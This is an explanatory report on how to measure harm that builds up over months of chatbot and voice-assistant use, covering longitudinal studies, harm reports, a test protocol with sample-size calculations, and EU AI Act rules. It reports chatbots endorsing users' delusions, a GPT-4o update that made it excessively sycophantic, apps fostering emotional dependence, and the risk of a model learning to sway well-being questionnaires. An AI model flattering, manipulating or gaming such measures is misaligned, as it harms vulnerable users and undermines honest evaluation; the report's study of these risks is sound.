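More frequent surveys can reveal changes that two surveys a year apart would miss. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.ai and had them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. After each session, participants answered the same 22 sets of questions they had earlier answered about their own companions.

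In week 1, people rated the new chatbot much like their own companion on many of the measures. The ratings moved apart on 16 of the 22 measures in week 2, and most of these moved closer again from week 3. For attachment, the gap on a seven-point scale was 0.30 points in week 1, 0.79 in week 2 and 0.24 in week 4. A two-week study would have found people feeling less warmly towards the new chatbot and missed the later narrowing of the gap.

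The departure of dissatisfied users can't explain most of the change in the attachment gap. Although only 84 people took part in the last week, just 11 left between weeks 2 and 4. To close the gap by themselves, those 11 would have had to score nearly five points lower than the people who stayed, which is hardly possible on a seven-point scale.

The study had no comparison group, so people may have been getting used to the questions as well as to the chatbot. Hwang and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new one. If years of being misheard carry over in the same way, as they may have in Wenzel et al.'s experiment, a study of errors could make a new assistant look more harmful than it is.

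### 185 reports of harm

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of clinically experienced raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Isolation appeared in 56.8% of all accounts and job loss in 16.8%. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

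Only 64 accounts gave the length of chatbot use, and the median among them was 12 months. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge through sustained use, but this median alone is weak support because 12 months may be ordinary. In the Character.ai survey, which didn't select people for harm, 49.5% had used the platform for more than a year at the start, so the median there was also about 12 months. The median from the accounts also doesn't measure how long people had used a chatbot before the trouble began.

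The 185 accounts can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and never found the form, or how many used chatbots as much without harm. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, according to a news report that Sharma and colleagues cite, so OpenAI's 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, so this figure isn't a count of people it harmed.

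The accounts also cannot establish a cause. People wrote them afterwards, believing that a chatbot was responsible, and the researchers had no way to check the diagnoses. In 32.4% of cases, the affected person already had a psychiatric diagnosis. The answers also depend on who fills in the form, since the share of accounts that mentioned isolation differed by 54 percentage points between users and other people. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signals. Such reports are useful for discovering possible harms and deciding what a larger study should measure. They should not be counted as independent confirmation of the chat logs, since many of those logs came from the same support group.

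### When the product changes during the study

Companies update chatbots while researchers are studying them, so a change in the product may have caused a change in users. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT remember information across chats. Either change could have contributed. But chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened that August, when people were more likely to report harm from the past few months than harm from two years earlier.

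Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a year of conversations that Claude users had rated. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The rise was gradual, which doesn't fit a new model having a sudden effect. The researchers suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people may have been giving ratings.

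Better models could even raise the share of ratings that concern troubling conversations without any increase in their number. If 50 of every 100 ratings concern simple failures and five concern troubling conversations, the troubling share is 5%. If improvements cut the simple failures to 20, the same five ratings make up about 7% of the remaining 70.

Researchers can't separate these explanations without knowing which model each person was using and when, and they often lack that information. Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the model for nine of their 19 participants. Zhang and colleagues had no information about changes at Character.ai during the 20 months of their surveys.

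### Errors that leave no record

Usage logs miss some errors because the user has already given up. For example, someone may stop asking for a musician whose name the assistant always gets wrong. A device that fails to respond when called may also record nothing, and after a few attempts the person may turn on the light by hand.

Usage logs record some errors as successes. If a voice assistant plays the wrong song, a repeated request suggests the error, but someone who just turns it off leaves the same record as someone who has heard enough music. About a fifth of respondents in Liang and Wassink's survey had asked a relative to speak to the device for them, which the log shows as a request that worked.

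Undervaluing can be invisible even in a complete log, where salary advice that is too low looks like any other advice.

When users give up on a system, it also becomes harder to tell from the log which users its errors affect most. If users tend to leave after their third failure, hardly anyone in the log will have ten, however badly the system serves them. An analyst who searched the log for people with ten or more failures could then wrongly conclude that the errors were spread thinly over many users.

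## Designing a test for cumulative harm

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to test for harm that builds up over months of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for measures of how people change as they use a model, conversation records that cover long periods, and training methods that use both. In its example, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but a warning if it is spread over ten weekly sessions, although the amount of text is about the same.

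Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Above all, they want evaluators to avoid concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. They suggest that evaluators vary the order in which a user discloses things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings, and that companies then publish which configuration they tested, on whom and for how long.

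*Position*, which argues for optimising models for well-being, proposes that companies offer an opt-in mode trained for long-term outcomes. The companies would ask its users follow-up questions days or weeks later, rerun the same tests after every major update, and compare groups to see which get agreement and which get pushback.

All three papers recommend collecting evidence repeatedly, from people as well as from outputs. Mitchell and colleagues and *Position* propose using the measurements in training, while Li and colleagues concentrate on evaluation and safeguards. Training on the measurements requires care because a model trained to raise scores on a well-being questionnaire might learn to influence how people answer it, and the questionnaire would then stop being an independent test. A company that trains on one measure should therefore use a different one for testing.

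None of the papers gives a pass mark, the number of people a test needs, or the size of change in users that should stop a release. Most of their examples are chatbots that advise, flatter or befriend people, where it is hard to agree even on what counts as an error. A voice assistant is an easier case for a complete design, because there is usually a right answer about what the person asked for.

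### A protocol for a voice assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its voice assistant harms the people it fails most often. Its evaluators could take these steps:

1. Make the person the unit of analysis, with a separate failure rate for each.
2. Estimate from real use how many requests people make and of what kinds.
3. Record a panel of speakers making those requests, and replay the recordings to the assistant.
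4. Report failures per person at the median and the 95th percentile.
5. Run a randomised study to find out whether the failures leave people worse off.
6. Apply a decision rule that the evaluators wrote down before they collected any data.

The home recordings by Mahmood and colleagues are a reasonable starting point for estimating exposure. They contain 2,552 turns from 15 homes over four weeks, or about six a day per home and 2,200 a year. Logs alone would underrepresent requests that never work, because people stop making them. The evaluators should therefore also ask the panel what they would like to use the assistant for.

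Replaying recordings keeps the speech constant. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested speech recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,470 recordings in which US speakers all read the same prompted sentences, so differences in error rate can't come from vocabulary. The panel could also read from a shared list of requests, and add some in their own words, since people rarely talk to a kitchen speaker the way they read aloud.

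People can slow down, rephrase or put on a "white voice" after a failure, but a recording stays the same. This is mostly an advantage here, because replaying it shows how many failures people would encounter if they spoke naturally. The replay doesn't measure the effort of adapting, so the human study has to measure it.

The test needs many recordings from each person. If every speaker had the same 10% failure rate, luck alone would put the 95th percentile at 18% with 50 recordings each, and the evaluators might think they had found a badly served group. With 500 recordings each, the 95th percentile would be about 12%. As a further safeguard, evaluators can split each person's recordings in half and check whether the same people do badly in both halves.

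#### Reporting the people at the far end

The median describes a typical user, and one user in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile. In the example of two worlds with the same 1% error rate, the median is two errors in world A and zero in world B, while the 95th percentile is five in world A and 20 in world B. Together, these figures show that errors are concentrated among fewer users in world B, which can't be seen from the average.

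*Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026), a precedent from speech research, reports the mean, median, and 90th and 99th percentiles of word error rates across groups of recordings that stand in for speakers. In Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, 25.5% of these groups had error rates above 10%. VoxPopuli, another collection, had a higher average error rate but a less extreme tail, so ranking the two by their averages would have misrepresented where the worst-served speakers were.

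Common practice in fairness testing can work against this aim. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends averaging each speaker's results before averaging over a group, so that people with many recordings don't dominate. But it also treats a speaker whom the system understands much worse than the rest as a possible contaminant to remove. That is sensible when researchers have only a few speakers and want to know how a group generally fares, but evaluators testing for cumulative harm are looking for such speakers.

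The table uses invented numbers to show two versions of an assistant with the same average. The yearly figures assume 2,200 requests.

| Failed requests | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| Median person | 9% (about 200 a year) | 6% (about 130 a year) |
| Person at the 95th percentile | 16% (about 350 a year) | 35% (about 770 a year) |

Most people would be better off with version 2, but it would fail if the company had set a limit of 20% at the 95th percentile (also invented). Whether it should fail depends on how damage grows with the number of errors and how much weight the company gives to the worst-off users, so a statistic alone can't settle it.

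The 95th percentile can also miss harm concentrated in a small group. It would be zero if the assistant failed 4% of users nearly every time and served everyone else perfectly. So the evaluators should also report how many people exceed a fixed limit. They also need a large panel, because with 100 speakers only about five lie above the 95th percentile.

Failures also differ in their effects. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech AI, includes studies that found differences between accents in how successful people thought an interaction was and how hard it was to recover from errors. If recovery took ten seconds, the person at the 95th percentile would lose about an hour a year with version 1 and just over two hours with version 2. Both are small amounts of time, so the protocol needs a separate study of how the failures affect people.

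### The human study and what it costs

The fairest design is probably a delayed upgrade, in which a random half of the volunteers get a better recogniser some months before the rest. The researchers would pick one main outcome in advance, such as how self-conscious people feel when they speak to the device, and measure it at the start and after one, three and six months.

How many volunteers would this take? Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing the averages of two groups:

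people per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and d is Cohen's d. For d = 0.2, the result is 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 393 people in each group. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, about 1,570 per group.

The study needs 393 people in each group at the end. If only 37% of people return, as in the year-long survey of Character.ai users, it has to start with about 1,060 in each group, or 2,120 altogether. If 84% stay, as in the paid three-week trial of sycophancy, about 470 per group is enough. Recruiting more people keeps the sample large enough but doesn't prevent selective dropout, since the people the assistant hurt most may still be the ones who leave.

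Adjusting for people's answers at the start reduces the number of participants needed. If the first and last answers correlate at 0.7, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.7², which brings it to about 200 finishers per group. At a 37% return rate, each group needs about 540 people at the start.

A test for cumulative harm should be planned around the smallest difference that would matter, not the strongest published result. Naqvi and colleagues recommend this approach and treat published effects as upper bounds, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. Wenzel et al. found a drop of nearly one standard deviation in Black participants' ratings of the assistant. A study designed to detect a drop that large would need only about 16 people per group, and would have almost no chance of detecting a small change in self-esteem six months later.

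The choice of volunteers matters even more. Suppose misrecognition lowers the outcome by 0.4 standard deviations, but only for the tenth of users with the most failures. The average effect across all users is then 0.04 standard deviations, and the study would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. If the researchers used the replay to find and enrol only that tenth, they would need about 100 per group, few enough to make the human study practical.

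Li and colleagues answer the complaint that such research is expensive and may delay useful products. They scale the evidence they require to the product's purpose, so a tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a persistent personal adviser. Similarly, a company could run the replay on every version of its assistant and pay for a human study only when the replay shows that some people encounter far more failures than others.

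### Fixing the decision rule

It is better to require the company to rule out harm above some limit than to pass the assistant unless the study finds significant harm. The second rule would reward bad studies, since a study of 20 people would hardly ever find anything. The table shows how the first rule would work with 393 finishers per group and an illustrative limit of 0.2 standard deviations. The difference is how much worse off people with the ordinary recogniser were than people with the better one.

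| Measured difference | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | Pass, because the whole interval is below 0.2 |
| 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | Inconclusive |
| 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | Fail, because the whole interval is above zero |

If the better recogniser really made no difference, the assistant would pass about 80% of the time. With 50 people per group, the interval would extend 0.39 in each direction, so the assistant could pass only if people with the *ordinary* recogniser came out clearly better off. The company therefore has an incentive to run a large study. It also has to decide beforehand how to handle an inconclusive result, or it will be tempted to treat it as a pass.

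The rule measures only the harm that the better recogniser prevents. If the better recogniser removes half of the failures, the other half may still cause harm in both groups, and a pass means only that the improvement made little difference. The researchers should report how many failures the better recogniser removed.

The choice of 0.2 is a convention, and a questionable one here. Naqvi and colleagues note that on many patient questionnaires, people notice a change of about half a standard deviation. The evaluators should therefore also report how many people in each group worsened by at least half a standard deviation. As Li and colleagues point out, the standard for what counts as harm should be open to scrutiny, and people whom the assistant often mishears should clearly have a say in setting it.

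### Objections

#### Long records invade people's privacy

A year of voice recordings from someone's kitchen would reveal far more about them than an error rate. Li and colleagues warn that concern about trajectories must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and want evaluators to collect little data, keep it briefly and get consent. *Position* answers the same objection by arguing that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking. This is a fair point about companies, but it doesn't reduce the privacy risk of collecting new recordings.

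Mitchell and colleagues suggest technical protections, including *local differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise cancels out in an average over thousands of people, but it obscures each person's error rate, which this test has to measure. Replaying recordings that volunteers made for the purpose avoids most of the problem, because nobody has to listen in on a home to find out whom the assistant mishears.

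#### Software can't read people's feelings from their words

Questionnaires are tedious, so some researchers train models to estimate a person's answers from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a useful starting point but concede that such estimates are at best weak approximations that hold in a particular context. A person may feel low without ever mentioning it. The methods also lean towards Western ideas of how people express distress.

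For a voice assistant, the objection is nearly decisive, because a command like "Set a timer for ten minutes" contains almost no information about self-esteem. Worse, the text would come from the same recogniser that mishears the speaker, so the estimates would be least accurate for the people it mishears most. Asking people directly is slower but avoids this problem.

#### The model will change during the study

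A six-month study may outlast several versions of the product. The company could freeze the version that volunteers use, but the result would apply to an assistant it no longer sells. If it allows updates, both groups get them, so the comparison stays fair. However, an update that improves the ordinary recogniser will shrink the difference between the groups.

By replaying the recordings to every version, the evaluators can measure how large the difference in failures was in each month. They can also decide whether an old result still applies. If a new version fails the same people about as often, the findings of the human study probably carry over. If the failures have shifted to other people, the company should repeat the study. This assumes that the number of failures determines the effect on people. A new version that apologised at length after each failure could affect people differently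 at the same error rate.

#### The study might hurt people

Simulated users would avoid this risk, but as Li and colleagues say, simulated distress is not evidence of distress in people. In the delayed-upgrade design, nobody gets a worse assistant than they already had, but half of the volunteers wait for a recogniser that the company believes is better. The wait is easiest to defend if the company couldn't have supplied everyone at once, and if the researchers agree beforehand to end it early if the first results show clear harm.

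#### Other things in people's lives may be responsible

Random assignment deals well with outside events such as losing a job, but not with harm that several products cause together. Suppose that damage starts at ten failures a week, and that a person's smart speaker, phone, car and bank each contribute five. A perfect recogniser in the speaker would cut the total from 20 to 15, which is still above ten, so the person would be no better off. The speaker would pass its test, and so would the phone, the car and the bank if their makers ran the same study, even though together they cause the damage. To detect this, researchers would have to improve several products for the same people at once, perhaps with a voice profile that works on all of them. This is the hardest of these objections to answer because rival companies would have to cooperate.

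### Accumulated harm in EU law

*Recital 29* of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, is an explanatory paragraph that mentions accumulated harm. It concerns AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, "including harms that may be accumulated over time". The Act's related bans cover manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neither the recital nor the bans are about small errors in general.

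In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission considers psychological harms particularly significant because they may build up without being apparent at first, though it accepts that they are harder to measure. When judging whether harm is significant, authorities can consider the cumulative effects of several actions. Brief, reversible effects may count for less, "unless they occur frequently". The harm need not have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely.

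There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. Events in a user's private life that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen don't count towards that link. A log of someone's growing distress would therefore not be enough on its own, and a randomised comparison would be much stronger evidence.

The European Commission sets no numerical threshold for significance and leaves it to case-by-case assessment. According to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

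The Commission's examples of what the ban on manipulation might cover include a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. A voice assistant that keeps mishearing someone with aphasia almost certainly falls outside both bans. The guidelines state that applications that are "simply inaccessible" to people with disabilities don't exploit their vulnerabilities, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply. Undervaluing comes under a different part of the act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that scores exams or sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk, a category the law regulates but doesn't ban.
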